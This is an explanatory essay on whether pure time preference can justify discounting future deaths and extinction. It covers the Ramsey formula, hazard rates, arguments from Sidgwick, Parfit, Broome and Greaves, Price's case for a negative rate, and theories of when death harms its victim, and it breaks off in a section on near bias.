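# Can Pure Time Preference Discount Future Lives Lost to Catastrophe?

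## What it means to discount a future life

Pure time preference is the practice of giving well-being less weight because it comes later. Economists express it as a yearly rate, δ (delta). If δ is 1%, happiness next year counts for about 1% less than the same happiness this year, and the reduction compounds. Philosophers and economists have argued about the practice since the nineteenth century, in recent decades often over climate change and nuclear waste. People who reject it hold to temporal neutrality, the view that the date of a benefit or harm makes no difference to how much it counts, so δ is zero. The dispute matters most when the future losses are deaths, or when a catastrophe would leave nobody alive.

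Suppose a government has money for only one of two projects. It can buy hospital equipment that will save 100 people this year, or it can seal a store of radioactive waste that will otherwise leak in 300 years and kill 10,000 people. Assume that the engineers are certain about the leak and that nobody will fix it before then. If a death counts the same whenever it happens, sealing the store does 100 times as much good. If the government discounts lives at 1% a year, the 10,000 deaths count for as much as about 505 deaths now, and sealing the store is still better. At 2% they count for about 26, and the government should buy the equipment. The two projects count equally at a rate of about 1.5%.

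An official looking for a single discount rate to settle this choice will find very different figures. Two of the best known come from the economics of climate change, where Nicholas Stern used 1.4% and William Nordhaus used 5%. At Stern's rate the government would seal the store, but at Nordhaus's the 10,000 deaths together count for less than a hundredth of one present death. Most of each figure has nothing to do with how much a later life is worth, so the official needs to break both into their components before using either.

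### The Ramsey formula

The usual recipe goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928, and who himself thought it indefensible to discount later enjoyments. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives it as

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a public body reduces the value of future consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of average consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. In *Discounting*, Heal calls r the "consumption discount rate" and δ the "utility discount rate", which makes clear what each rate discounts.

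The formula comes from a sum. Picture a planner who adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, multiplies each date's total by a weight Δ(t) that shrinks at the rate δ, and then adds the results across all dates:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is their average consumption, and u(c) is the well-being that one person gets from consuming c. If the planner gives up a little consumption today to have one more unit at date t, that unit adds Δ(t) times the well-being that a further unit brings to someone who already consumes c(t). Over time, Δ(t) falls at the rate δ, and the well-being from a further unit falls at the rate ηg, because consumption grows at the rate g and each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of the next unit by about η%. The product therefore falls at the rate r, which is the sum of δ and ηg.

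Stern's inputs were a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, so r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. An η of 1 means that doubling someone's consumption halves the good that a further dollar does her. Greaves describes a thought experiment that makes such numbers easier to judge, in which money is taken from a person with £50,000 and given to a person with £20,000, but some of it is lost on the way. With η at 1, the transfer is an improvement as long as less than 60% is lost. Over a century, growth of 1.3% makes people about 3.6 times as rich, so an extra dollar then does about 27% as much good as a dollar now. Including Stern's δ lowers that only to about 25%, so nearly all of the discount comes from the recipients being richer.

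Nordhaus's 5% discount rate is 1 + 2 × 2. Without pure time preference (δ = 0), it would still be 4%, and France's 2005 Lebègue report reached 4% in this way. A government can therefore count everybody's well-being equally, whenever they live, and still discount future money quite steeply. If people become poorer, growth (g) is negative, and an extra dollar does more good later than now.

### Goods and well-being

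The later an ordinary good is delivered, the less it costs today, even if nobody cares less about later people. The philosopher John Broome (1994) illustrates this with wine in *Discounting the Future*. Someone with $100 can buy twenty bottles today at $5 each. If she instead banks the money at 10% interest and the price rises to $5.25 by next year, she can buy about twenty-one bottles then. A bottle of next year's wine therefore costs her roughly $4.76 today.

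Broome traces the difference mainly to technology. A forest that stands for another year yields more timber, and an economy that consumes a little less this year can raise next year's output by more than it gave up. Future goods are therefore cheaper, and people buy more of them until one more is worth less to them than one more present good. So a planner who values future wine below present wine may be measuring people's well-being accurately, with δ at zero. Broome thinks much of the quarrel between economists and philosophers is a misunderstanding, because economists typically discount commodities and philosophers take them to be discounting well-being.

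Broome (1992) argues in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* that saving a twenty-year-old next year presumably brings about as much benefit as saving a twenty-year-old today. Economic growth therefore gives no reason to discount the later rescue. If richer people have better lives, they may even lose more by dying. Broome concludes that governments should discount life saving at the pure rate, not the market interest rate. In the Ramsey formula, the growth term ηg drops out and only δ remains, so the dispute over δ matters much more for deaths than for money.

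Analysts often put a price on the life instead, and then discount the price. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, works through a case in which a project saves 100 people in thirty years' time, valued at $20 million each. At 5%, the $2 billion total shrinks to $463 million. If the analyst also prices a present life at $20 million, those hundred people count for as much as 23 people today. Sunstein and Rowell, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, defend this kind of discounting. They argue that regulators discount only the money they might spend on reducing risks, never life itself. But they concede that what the present owes the future needs a separate analysis, and the choice between the hospital and the waste store raises that question.

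The money still matters, because life saving is something an economy produces, and resources that a government invests today could save more people next year. Broome sees a paradox in this. If later rescues are cheaper and just as valuable, the government should postpone this year's life saving to next year, next year's to the year after, and so on, so that it never saves anyone. His tentative solution is that a society will tend to rescue first the people with the most to gain, such as the young. As it saves more lives, it reaches people with less life ahead of them, until the lower benefit cancels the lower price. At that point an average future rescue is worth less, and a discount is justified. But Broome points out that there is no market in life saving to bring this about, so an analyst has to look directly at how much well-being each rescue would add rather than infer it from an interest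 rate.

Investment can also change what the government should do about the waste. If the repair can wait 299 years, $1 million set aside at 3% would grow to nearly $7 billion, so it may be wiser to leave the future a fund than a sealed store. This does not affect how bad the 10,000 deaths would be, and the argument for the fund fails if nobody sets it up or if someone raids it. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit makes a similar point about birth deformities in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. A small sum invested now could compensate a child born with a deformity in twenty years, so later deformities may cost less to compensate, but the lower cost is irrelevant if no one is going to pay the compensation. Broome thinks Parfit concedes too much even here. The fund grows because future goods are worth less at the margin, so the later child will need more of them to make up for the same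 harm, and in equilibrium a later deformity costs as much to compensate as one today.

### A lower weight or a lower chance

Uncertainty is another reason to worry less about distant deaths while keeping δ at zero. Parfit imagines radiation escaping four centuries from now. By then people may have invented a countermeasure or medical remedy, and a great optimist might think the escape a billion times less likely to kill. Parfit does not object to this reasoning, since deaths that never happen do not matter, but he argues that it gives no reason to think the deaths any less bad if they do happen. He also denies that forecasts become less reliable by a steady percentage each year. Some become more reliable with distance. For example, a steel drum is more likely to have rusted through in 400 years than in 40.

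One sort of uncertainty does fit naturally into a yearly rate. Call h the hazard rate, the yearly probability that a catastrophe removes the future people in question altogether. If h stays constant, the chance that they exist at time t is e^(−ht). Pure time preference gives each of them a weight of e^(−δt). Multiply the two and the result is

e^(−(δ + h)t)

The rates add, so a person who sees only the total can't tell how much of it is preference and how much is risk. According to Greaves, for example, the Stern Review accepts the ethical arguments for a zero rate of pure time preference, but sets δ at 0.1% to represent a yearly risk of human extinction from causes other than climate change. This δ is therefore an h, and it implies a roughly 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century and a 39% chance that it does so within five.

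If someone could prove that people will be living beside the waste store in 300 years, h would fall to zero for them, and a planner who discounted only for risk would count their deaths in full, while one with a positive δ would still count them for less. Evidence about wars, asteroids or epidemics can change an estimate of h but gives no reason to change δ. A hazard rate can also vary from century to century, and people can change it. A government that makes a catastrophe less likely lowers h and so raises the expected number of people in every later year. A planner who treats the hazard as part of a fixed time preference will miss that benefit.

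### What compounding does to a life

The table gives the weight of one life at various times in the future, where a life now has a weight of 1. Each entry is 1 divided by (1 + the yearly rate) raised to the number of years. The formula is the same whether the rate represents time preference, a hazard or a mixture of the two.

| Yearly rate | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
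| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.0069 (1 in 145) |
| 3% | 0.55 | 0.052 (1 in 19) | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.0076 (1 in 132) | 1 in 39 billion |

Over twenty years, the choice of discount rate matters about as much as most policy assumptions, but over five hundred it largely determines the result. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% cuts the weight of a life by about a third after twenty years, and by a factor of about 18,000 after five hundred. Greaves makes a similar comparison for money, finding that costs and benefits a century away are worth more than 54 times as much at 2% as at 6%.

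Using the same arithmetic, Parfit writes that at 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. This is slightly off. 1.05 to the power of 400 is about 300 million, so a billion deaths in 400 years would still outweigh three deaths now. Continuous compounding, which the exponential formula above uses, gives 485 million, which is also too low. The claim becomes true at about 425 years, or at 400 years if the rate is 5.3%. Samida and Weisbach cite a safer version from Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who compare one death today with a billion deaths in 500 years. At 5%, those billion deaths count for about a fortieth of one death today.

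Parfit is imprecise elsewhere too. He says that at a rate of 10%, effects next year count more than ten times as much as effects in twenty years, but the true ratio is between six and seven. These errors do little damage to his point, because a reader who is appalled that one death could outweigh a billion is unlikely to be much reassured that it takes four.

### Deaths, and lives that never begin

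The waste store kills people who would otherwise have gone on living. Extinction does that too, but it also prevents anyone from living afterwards. If a disaster killed everyone next year, roughly eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. The loss would also include all the people who would have been born later, in however many centuries humanity would otherwise have had.

A diagram in Broome's 1992 book helps to distinguish the two. Time runs along the bottom, and every possible person has a row. A line in the row traces the person's well-being from birth to death, or the row stays blank if she never lives. An early death cuts one line short. Extinction cuts short every line in progress and leaves blank every row whose line would have started later.

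Discounting affects the two parts differently. The deaths happen at about the same time, so if the disaster is close, even a high δ reduces their weight only slightly, at least when a planner dates the whole loss to the moment of death. The missing lives would have been spread over all the later centuries, where the weights in the table become tiny. How much discounting removes in total depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted and how many people there would have been.

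The planner's sum V does not show the split, because it includes only the total well-being at each date. Broome gives the example of a world in which regular floods shorten people's lives and people respond by having more children. The population stays the same size and daily life is no worse. People now die younger, but a formula that adds up well-being date by date ranks this world equal to the one before the floods, because the additional births offset the deaths.

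The sum also wasn't designed to compare a world with people to one without them, because the standard framework, as Greaves notes, takes population size as given. Using V to compare populations of different sizes assumes total utilitarianism, the theory that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so that an extra happy life is always an improvement. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree. They think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist regardless of the choice, so they would count the eight billion deaths but not the lives that extinction would prevent, even with δ at zero. A low estimate of the harm from extinction can therefore come from a high δ or from leaving those lives out, and readers can't tell which from the estimate alone.

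## Arguments that a life counts the same whenever it is lived

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that δ should be zero, though he suspects that they have overlooked something. They argue that a death in 2326 is as bad for the person who dies as a death this year, so it should count for as much. This inference requires some assumptions, and critics of neutrality have attacked most of them.

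### From Sidgwick to Ramsey

The classic statement is in *The Methods of Ethics*, by the Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick (1907). One of the few moral principles he found both self-evident and substantive is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". A present good may still deserve preference because it is more certain, and a week in ten years' time may matter more than this week if the person will by then have more money or a greater capacity for happiness. The principle rules out only treating the fact that one moment comes before another as a reason in itself. Sidgwick adds that the principle doesn't depend on pleasure being the only good, and applies to any account on which the good of a life is made up of parts that occur at different times.

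Sidgwick pairs this principle about a single life with one about different people, which says that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case. He applies this to posterity too, arguing that the time at which someone lives can't change the value of their happiness, although it is less certain how present actions will affect later people, or whether those people will exist at all. In terms of the Ramsey formula, Sidgwick accepts a hazard rate but rejects δ.

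The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that people discount the future because our "telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures on a smaller scale than present ones. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, agreed. He called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". Ramsey's remark is often quoted, but it takes up half a sentence in a list of simplifying assumptions, and he gives no argument for it.

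Later in the same article he works out how much a society would save if it did discount, using the example of a rate that halves the weight of enjoyment every century (about 0.7% a year). He insists that the rate be constant. If people discounted more steeply over the first fifty years than afterwards, those alive in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but those alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. The generations would then disagree about how much to save.

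Ramsey had sounded different three years earlier. In a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, published in 1931 after his death, he said he pictured the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time. The world would one day cool and everything would die, but that was a long way off, and its present value at compound discount was almost nothing. Defenders of neutrality like to quote Ramsey, but he too had discounted human extinction nearly to zero. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the talk was about how he felt and the article was about what a nation should save. But the talk makes it harder to believe that only people with poor imaginations discount the future.

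### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument for temporal neutrality about deaths looks like this:

1. If two equal losses of well-being count differently, some difference between them must justify it.
2. A difference in date alone does not justify it.
3. Other facts that tend to come with a later date, such as a lower probability or richer victims, can be counted separately.
4. So two losses that are equal in size, and alike in everything except their date, count equally.
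5. A death in 2326 can cost its victim as much well-being as a death now.
6. So, if everything else is equal, it counts for as much.

The argument needs premise 1, which is easy to overlook, because premise 2 alone establishes only that a date can't justify a lower weight. Equal weight follows only if equality is the default when there is no reason to weigh either life more. Sidgwick supports this default with a principle of justice. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, the mere fact that they are different individuals can't make it right for A to treat B that way, so anyone who wants to treat them differently has the burden of proof. Accepting this principle doesn't commit anyone to comparing losses at different dates, but an official who can fund only one of the hospital and the waste store has to compare them somehow.

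Most of the support for premise 2 is intuition. Greaves gives the example of curing someone's headache. If the patient's psychology, circumstances and what they deserve stay the same, it is hard to see how the value of the cure could depend on the year. Sidgwick found his principles as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes. He also admitted that it is fair to ask an egoist who demands a reason to care about other people why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. If the egoist sees no reason to do either, Sidgwick has no further argument to give him.

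Three arguments are meant to give this view more support than intuition does. The economist Tyler Cowen appeals to the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Greaves illustrates Cowen's argument with a woman called Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and nobody else would be affected, so the later life is the better outcome. But at a δ of 1%, a life a century later has a weight of only 0.37, so the planner would want Sarah to live now unless her later life were about 2.7 times as good.

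Hardly anyone could have lived in a different century, although a frozen embryo that doctors could implant now or decades from now comes close. The argument also doesn't cover the waste store, whose victims are different people from the hospital's patients, unless we also assume that it doesn't matter which person has a life of a given quality. Suppose we move Sarah to the next century without making her life better or worse, and then replace her with a stranger whose life is just as good. If neither step changes the value of the outcome, the date makes no difference between strangers either.

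Greaves's other argument concerns the past. A constant δ, if it also applies to the past, makes past deaths worse than present ones. At 1%, one person who died in the Black Death in 1348 would count for about 850 people who die this year, which is absurd. A planner could avoid this by discounting only the future, but then her judgements would change as time passes. Suppose she discounts at 2% and can save either 100 people in fifty years or 150 people in a hundred years. Today she chooses the 100, because the 150 count for only about 56 at the date of the earlier rescue. A century from now, with both dates in the past, she would think that she should have saved the 150, and she can foresee this today. Greaves adds that the planner will never try to reverse her decision while she still can, but will only regret it later, which is arguably less serious.

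Cowen and Parfit, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), take the point of view of a future victim, someone who has just turned twenty-one and learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss of sixty years of her life would have counted, in Cleopatra's time, as less than three seconds of life. A defender of discounting could answer that the rate should fall over such long periods, but would then face Ramsey's problem of generations that disagree.

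### Radiation and distance

Parfit thinks people are tempted to discount because they confuse the facts that premise 3 separates. In his radiation case, they notice that a forecast for 400 years ahead may well be wrong, and conclude that the deaths would matter less even if it were right.

With the forecast held fixed, it is hard to find a difference that would make the later victims' deaths count for less. They would fall ill in the same way, lose as many years and leave similar grief behind. But much of the shock in Parfit's version comes from his 5% rate. At 1%, a death in 400 years counts for about a fiftieth of a present death. At 0.1%, it counts for about two-thirds, which few people would find monstrous. The radiation case is therefore strong evidence against high rates but weaker evidence against low ones. To rule out 0.1%, a neutralist has to rely on premise 2. If the date of a death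 is no reason at all to discount it, a small discount does less damage than a large one but is just as unfounded.

Parfit's comparison with space is meant to support that premise. Distance correlates with obligations that matter, just as time correlates with uncertainty and wealth. Our families often live in the same building as we do, and most of our fellow citizens live nearer to us than most foreigners do. But nobody thinks we may discount the effects of our actions by some percentage for each yard of distance. At 1% per kilometre, an official in Paris could justify letting thirty people die in London to save one person at home.

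The comparison between time and space counters arguments from correlation, because it shows how odd it would be to treat a rough guide to moral facts as a moral fact itself. But it can't prove that time resembles space in every way that matters. Some defenders of discounting rely on the fact that causes run only forward in time, for example. Ramsey's talk suggests another reply, since he applied his perspective to both space and time. Someone could discount distant people as well as later ones. That position is at least consistent, but its defenders would have trouble explaining to people in Marseille why their lives count for less.

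### Four familiar defences

Parfit lists six arguments for a social discount rate and rejects them all. Four are based on democracy, probability, opportunity cost and the wealth of later people. The other two, based on excessive sacrifice and special relations, raise separate issues.

Some writers argue that if most voters care less about the distant future, an elected government should too, and that doing otherwise would be paternalistic. Parfit replies that a belief in democracy is a belief about who should decide, so it bears on whether an official should overrule the voters but not on whether the voters are right. A majority might want an aggressive war and care nothing about the foreigners it would kill, and few democrats would think that the vote justified the indifference. Parfit's reply succeeds against anyone who treats public opinion as proof that later deaths matter less. It does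 not settle what the official should do when the public disagrees with her, although Broome has argued that the people who will bear the consequences have no vote.

Economists often make the democratic argument with interest rates instead of votes. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes market prices and ethics as the two dominant approaches to choosing a social discount rate. In Greaves's reconstruction of the market argument, the interest rate on credit markets reflects how willing people are to give up present consumption for future consumption, and a democratic government should use the same rate. Parfit's reply applies here too. The evidence is also weak, because a saver who demands 4% interest to postpone buying a car reveals very little about how she weighs the death of a stranger in 300 years.

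Parfit agrees that we ought to discount predictions that are more likely to be false, which concedes almost everything that defenders of discounting need in practice. He objects that people who express this as a time discount rate misdescribe their own view, because they believe that remote deaths are less likely but end up saying that they are less important.

None of this counts against a planner who openly uses an estimate of the hazard, h, as the yearly rate. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends positive utility discount rates along these lines against both Parfit and Broome. It argues that discounting future utility is rational as a way to allow for outcomes that do not depend on the planner's model, and that the resulting rates tend to be lower than the ones that describe people's behaviour. A neutralist can accept such a rate as long as it falls when the risk falls,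 in which case the disagreement is mostly about what to call it.

The argument from opportunity cost starts from the fact that an early benefit can sometimes produce further benefits. Parfit answers with the example of a proposed airport that would destroy beautiful countryside. Without the airport, people would enjoy the view next year and every year after that. They can't reinvest next year's enjoyment, so enjoying the view later involves no lost return. Years of life can't be reinvested either. An early rescue may have further effects, perhaps because the person saved is a nurse who will save other people, but a planner can add those effects to the total.

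The reply succeeds against discounting well-being but does not apply to discounting money. The government still needs interest rates to decide when to pay for sealing the store, but not to decide how bad the deaths would be.

The remaining arguments for a discount depend on later people being richer. A given sum does less good to someone richer, and some people also hold that even an equal benefit matters less if it goes to someone better off. Parfit calls both arguments good in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, an abridged version of his paper. But they support discounting benefits to better-off people whenever those people live, and some of our successors may be poorer than we are.

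When the loss is a death, the point about money no longer applies, for the reason Broome gave, but the distributive principle still does. If people in 2326 have much better lives than people today, someone who gives priority to the worse off could think that losing a year of life matters less in 2326 than it does now. Parfit's reply doesn't rule this out, but giving priority to the worse off won't always favour the present. Someone the leak kills at twenty may have had less good in her whole life than a hospital patient who is already seventy, and in that case the later victim has priority.

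Even if all four replies succeed, they rebut only four reasons for a positive δ. Someone may think of a fifth, so the case for neutrality still depends on premise 2.

### Common sense and preferences

Many people can follow these arguments and still care less about a death in 2326. On some theories of value, this matters because what is good depends on what people prefer. If people now alive prefer that lives go well sooner rather than later, such a theory can imply that earlier lives are more valuable, and δ then describes that preference.

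Whether a theory based on preferences supports discounting depends largely on whose preferences it counts. A person who dies from the leak in 2326 will have wanted to live as much as anyone in the hospital does, and to her 2326 is the present, so counting her preference gives no reason to discount her death. If the theory counts only the preferences of people alive now, it excludes hers before any discounting begins. Such a theory could still give future people less weight because they don't exist yet, but that reason applies equally to everyone born after 2150, whether they live in 2326 or 2826, whereas a δ of 1% gives someone in 2326 145 times as much weight as someone in 2826.

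Neutralists also doubt that pure time preference deserves much respect. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume called his own attraction to the nearer but smaller good a "natural infirmity" he wanted to be free of. When he considered a choice a year in advance, he always resolved to take the greater good, and the smaller one tempted him only as the date approached. A government with the same preference would plan generously for the distant future and abandon each plan as it came due.

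Hume's regret, Pigou's telescope and Ramsey's weak imagination explain why people would discount if discounting were a mistake, but they don't prove that it is one. Sidgwick himself thought that explaining where a moral belief comes from discredits it only if the explanation shows that the belief's causes tended to make it false. A woman who pictures the deaths of 2326 as vividly as she can, and still gives them half the weight of present deaths, isn't obviously failing to imagine them.

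Sidgwick conceded that common-sense benevolence falls somewhat short of his own principle. He thought this was partly because people generally do the most good by looking after a limited number of others who are close to them. He also thought that a "plain man" would refuse, without hesitation, to pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, if nobody else gained by it. He was guessing at the answer. The equivalent question about time is whether the plain man would let ten people die later to save one now, when nothing but the date differs. If he hesitates, neutralists have to say that common sense is wrong, and they have only premise 2 and the arguments from Sarah and the past to persuade him.

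### How bad an outcome is, and what to do about it

Even if the 10,000 later deaths are exactly as bad as 10,000 deaths today, the government may be free, or even obliged, to treat its 100 patients first. Similarly, a father can buy his daughter a birthday present with money that could have fed hungry children elsewhere without thinking that their hunger is any less bad. Greaves treats this as a direct answer to the appeal to impartiality. If morality permits partiality towards friends and family, it may also permit partiality towards people who live at the same time, and δ may reflect that permission. Mogensen similarly suggests that philosophers agree that δ should be zero because they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on the agent's own relation to the people affected.

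Cowen and Parfit accept the distinction and use it to reply. Even if future well-being is as valuable as present well-being, it does not follow that anyone must maximise the total. A temporally neutral theory can count every death equally and add, as a separate principle, that people may give some priority to those close to them.

A discounter can answer that the planner's sum V was never meant to measure value, and that it might instead rank actions by how advisable they are, taking partiality into account. But there is reason to doubt that a single discounted sum can represent partiality properly. The hospital's patients may have a claim on their own government that the people of 2326 lack. Discounting also favors the people of 2326 over those of 2426, which is much harder to justify, since the officials who are choosing will never meet either.

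Agent-relative reasons do not all favour the present. If the same government filled the store with waste, it will have caused the later deaths. Most people think a duty not to kill is stronger than a duty to rescue, and that gives the officials a reason of their own to seal the store, in addition to the number of people sealing it would save.

The neutralist's reply preserves the claim about value but makes it less decisive. The claim now covers only how bad each outcome would be. An official who cites only Sidgwick or Parfit still hasn't shown whether the government may choose the worse outcome for the sake of its own citizens.

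### The case for a negative rate

Price (2024), in *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations*, argues for a discount rate below zero, so that later people's well-being counts for more than ours. His premises are that there is reason to give priority to people who are more morally deserving, and reason to expect future people to be more deserving than we are.

Price supports the premise about desert with a case of two strangers in equal pain. Aggressor attacked Victim, and by a fluke the attack injured them both. A passer-by has a single dose of painkiller. She seems to have more reason to give it to Victim, although relieving Aggressor's pain would also be good. For the premise about the future, he relies on a long trend in which the average person's concern has widened from the tribe to most of humanity and, increasingly, to animals. He cites the abolition of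 slavery, the creation of human rights institutions and the animal advocacy movement, and treats the wars and genocides of recent centuries as outliers.

One objection is that future people may behave better only because they are lucky. Price agrees that they would earn no credit for being generous merely because wealth had made it easier, but he expects their moral attitudes to improve as well, and these are part of who a person is. Someone who doubts free will may reject desert altogether. Price replies that we have to decide under moral uncertainty, so a moderate degree of belief in desert is enough to give us some reason for a negative rate. Other considerations may outweigh that reason. For instance, a planner who also gives priority to the worse off, and who expects later people to be better off, has a reason for a positive rate.

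The painkiller case does not fully support Price's conclusion. Aggressor has the weaker claim largely because he caused Victim's injury. If a falling branch gave two strangers the same injury, and one merely held more enlightened views, it is much less clear that she should get the dose. Most future people will be related to us more like these two strangers than like Aggressor and Victim, though the people living beside the waste store may be an exception. A yearly rate is also a poor way to represent desert, because few people expect moral progress to compound so steadily. At −0.5%, a life in 500 years would count for about twelve times as much as a life now.

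Price presents his conclusion as one about pure time preference, but by Parfit's standard it isn't, because it gives future people extra weight for being better. A wicked generation in 2326 would get no extra weight. The argument therefore doesn't refute premise 2, but it does show that the facts set aside in premise 3 need not all favour the present. A planner who has rejected every argument for a positive rate still can't assume that lives at all dates deserve equal weight in practice, because she may have missed a reason to give later lives more.

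## Pain at a time and the goodness of a whole life

A planner who wants to discount a harm needs to know when it happens. A toothache is easy to date because it hurts on particular days, but an early death is harder. Suppose Nadia, born in 2100, dies instantly in an accident in 2130, and would otherwise have had fifty more good years. Her loss is far greater than that from a toothache, but she never experiences it, and she doesn't exist during the years she lost.

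The toothache is a hedonic harm, a bad experience that happens to someone at a particular time. Nadia's death is a harm to lifetime goodness, because it makes her life as a whole go worse than it would have gone. One event can do both kinds of harm, as when an illness causes years of pain and also ends a career. If only hedonic harms occur at a particular time, a yearly discount rate might apply to future suffering but not to future deaths.

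### When a death is bad

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death is not bad for the person who dies, because she isn't dead while she exists and no longer exists once she is dead. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, sets out the argument that philosophers now draw from this: whatever is bad for a person is bad for her at some time, there is no time at which death is bad for her, and so death is not bad for her. Epicurus also held that all good and evil consist in sensation, which the dead lack.

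According to the deprivation account, death is bad for someone to the extent that it deprives her of a good life. On this account, Nadia's death can be bad for her even if it doesn't hurt, because it prevents good experiences that she would have had. Adler discusses the philosopher Ben Bradley's version in most detail. In that version, the badness of a death is the difference between how good the victim's life was and how good it would have been in the most similar world without that death.

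The size of the loss therefore depends on the comparison. Bradley considers a twenty-year-old who steps in front of a bus and dies. An autopsy reveals an aneurysm that would have killed him within a week. He lost decades compared with a world where he has neither the accident nor the aneurysm, but at most a week compared with a world where only the accident is missing. Similarly, Nadia loses fifty years only if nothing else would have killed her sooner.

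Some philosophers, known as priorists, respond to Epicurus's point about timing by saying that death harms people while they are alive, usually by frustrating desires they already have. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, gives the example of Eric, who wants to write a great novel and would if he lived long enough. According to priorists, his early death makes him worse off while he still has the desire. Bramble finds it hard to believe that a later event could make Eric's present go worse. He adds the case of Luna, who dies before taking any interest in poetry but would have come to love it. She too seems to lose something, although her death frustrates no desire she ever had.

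Bradley instead places the harm after death. He argues that a dead person has a well-being level of zero, so at each moment from 2130 until about 2180, Nadia is worse off than she would have been. Bramble replies with the case of Rip, who has a wonderful childhood and a wonderful adulthood, separated by a very long period of unconsciousness. If Rip's level were zero throughout that period, his average well-being would be very low, but most people would say it was high. Bramble compares well-being to the volume of a radio. Turning the dial to zero leaves no sound at all, rather than a sound with zero volume. In his view, the unconscious and the dead likewise have no level of well-being.

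Bramble concludes that death can make someone worse off by lowering her lifetime well-being, without making her worse off at any time, a view known as atemporalism. Adler answers that at every time Nadia exists, even in infancy, she has the property of being worse off with the accident than without it. This sounds odd, but it means only that her life with the accident is worse for her than her life without it.

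This dispute changes the result for a planner who discounts from 2026 at 1% a year. If the harm occurs throughout the fifty years that Nadia misses, those years count as 13.9. If it all occurs at the moment of death, they count as 17.7. Some philosophers hold that a death is bad for its victim at all times, so Nadia's would already be bad for her in 2026, and there would be no delay to discount for. If atemporalism is right, the harm occurs at no particular time, so there is no number of years to put into the formula.

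The importance of preventing the accident hardly seems to depend on whether dead people have a well-being level of zero. More plausibly, the harm's importance doesn't come from its date. Neutralists can accept any answer to Epicurus that treats Nadia's death as a harm, because none of these answers changes how many good years she loses.

### Moments or whole lives

The question of timing is part of a wider disagreement about what a planner should add up. Time-slice welfarism ranks outcomes by how well off people are at each moment or stage of their lives. Lifetime welfarism, which Adler defends, ranks them by how well each person's life goes as a whole. The planner's sum V is a time-slice formula because it adds up well-being date by date.

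Time-slice and lifetime views often agree for a planner who adds up well-being without discounting. If a life's goodness is the sum of its moments and nobody's lifespan changes, adding up the moments gives the same total as adding up the lives. The views differ when the planner also cares about distribution. In one of Adler's examples, Mia has a well-being of 10 in each of two periods and Jude has 20 in each. In the alternative, they swap levels in the second period, so each has a lifetime total of 30. The two outcomes must be equally good on an impartial time-slice view, since each contains two tens and two twenties, but the alternative can be better on a lifetime view because it makes the two lives equal.

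Adler objects that time-slice views treat a sacrifice that benefits the same person later like one that benefits someone else. If Nadia studies hard at twenty so that she can have an easier time at forty, she benefits from her own effort. If a stranger gets the easier time instead, nobody has compensated her, and the arrangement may be unfair. Adler is criticizing the view that people who are badly off at a moment should get extra weight, but a sum that discounts each moment has the same defect, because its weights depend on when a gain or loss occurs and not on whose life it occurs in.

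Adler also argues that many of the goods in a life don't happen at a moment. Suppose that at noon Ahmed is adopting one goal, while in an alternative world he is working towards a different one. What happens at noon doesn't alone determine in which world he is better off, because that depends on whether he ever reaches either goal. Pain does happen at a moment, and Adler thinks that time-slice accounting may well suit animals that feel pain but have no sense of their own past and future. For example, if a farmer can feed only one of two cows this week, it hardly matters which has eaten better before.

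In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble denies that anyone has a level of well-being at a moment. If this is right, a rule that discounts well-being moment by moment has nothing to discount. But people would still feel pain on particular days, so a planner could discount that pain even if the sufferer had no level of well-being on those days.

Those who believe in momentary well-being disagree about how it contributes to a life. The simplest view, additivism, is that a life is as good as the sum of its moments. The philosopher David Velleman imagines two lives with the same sum, one that rises from a deprived childhood to a peaceful old age and one that declines from a blissful childhood into misery. Many people think the rising life is better. Discounting each moment implies the opposite. If each life has forty years at one level of well-being and forty at three times that level,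 then at a discount rate of 1% a year the declining life has a 22% higher total, only because its good years come first.

### Reasons to discount within one life

People seem to discount their own pleasures and pains. Near bias is the preference for having good experiences sooner and bad ones later. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, describes someone who prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but also prefers two cookies in eight days to one in seven. A time neutralist thinks the first choice is already a mistake, because it gives up pleasure merely to have it sooner. Greene says social scientists usually object only to the inconsistency between the two choices, which discounting at a constant exponential rate would avoid. A permissivist thinks neither choice is irrational.

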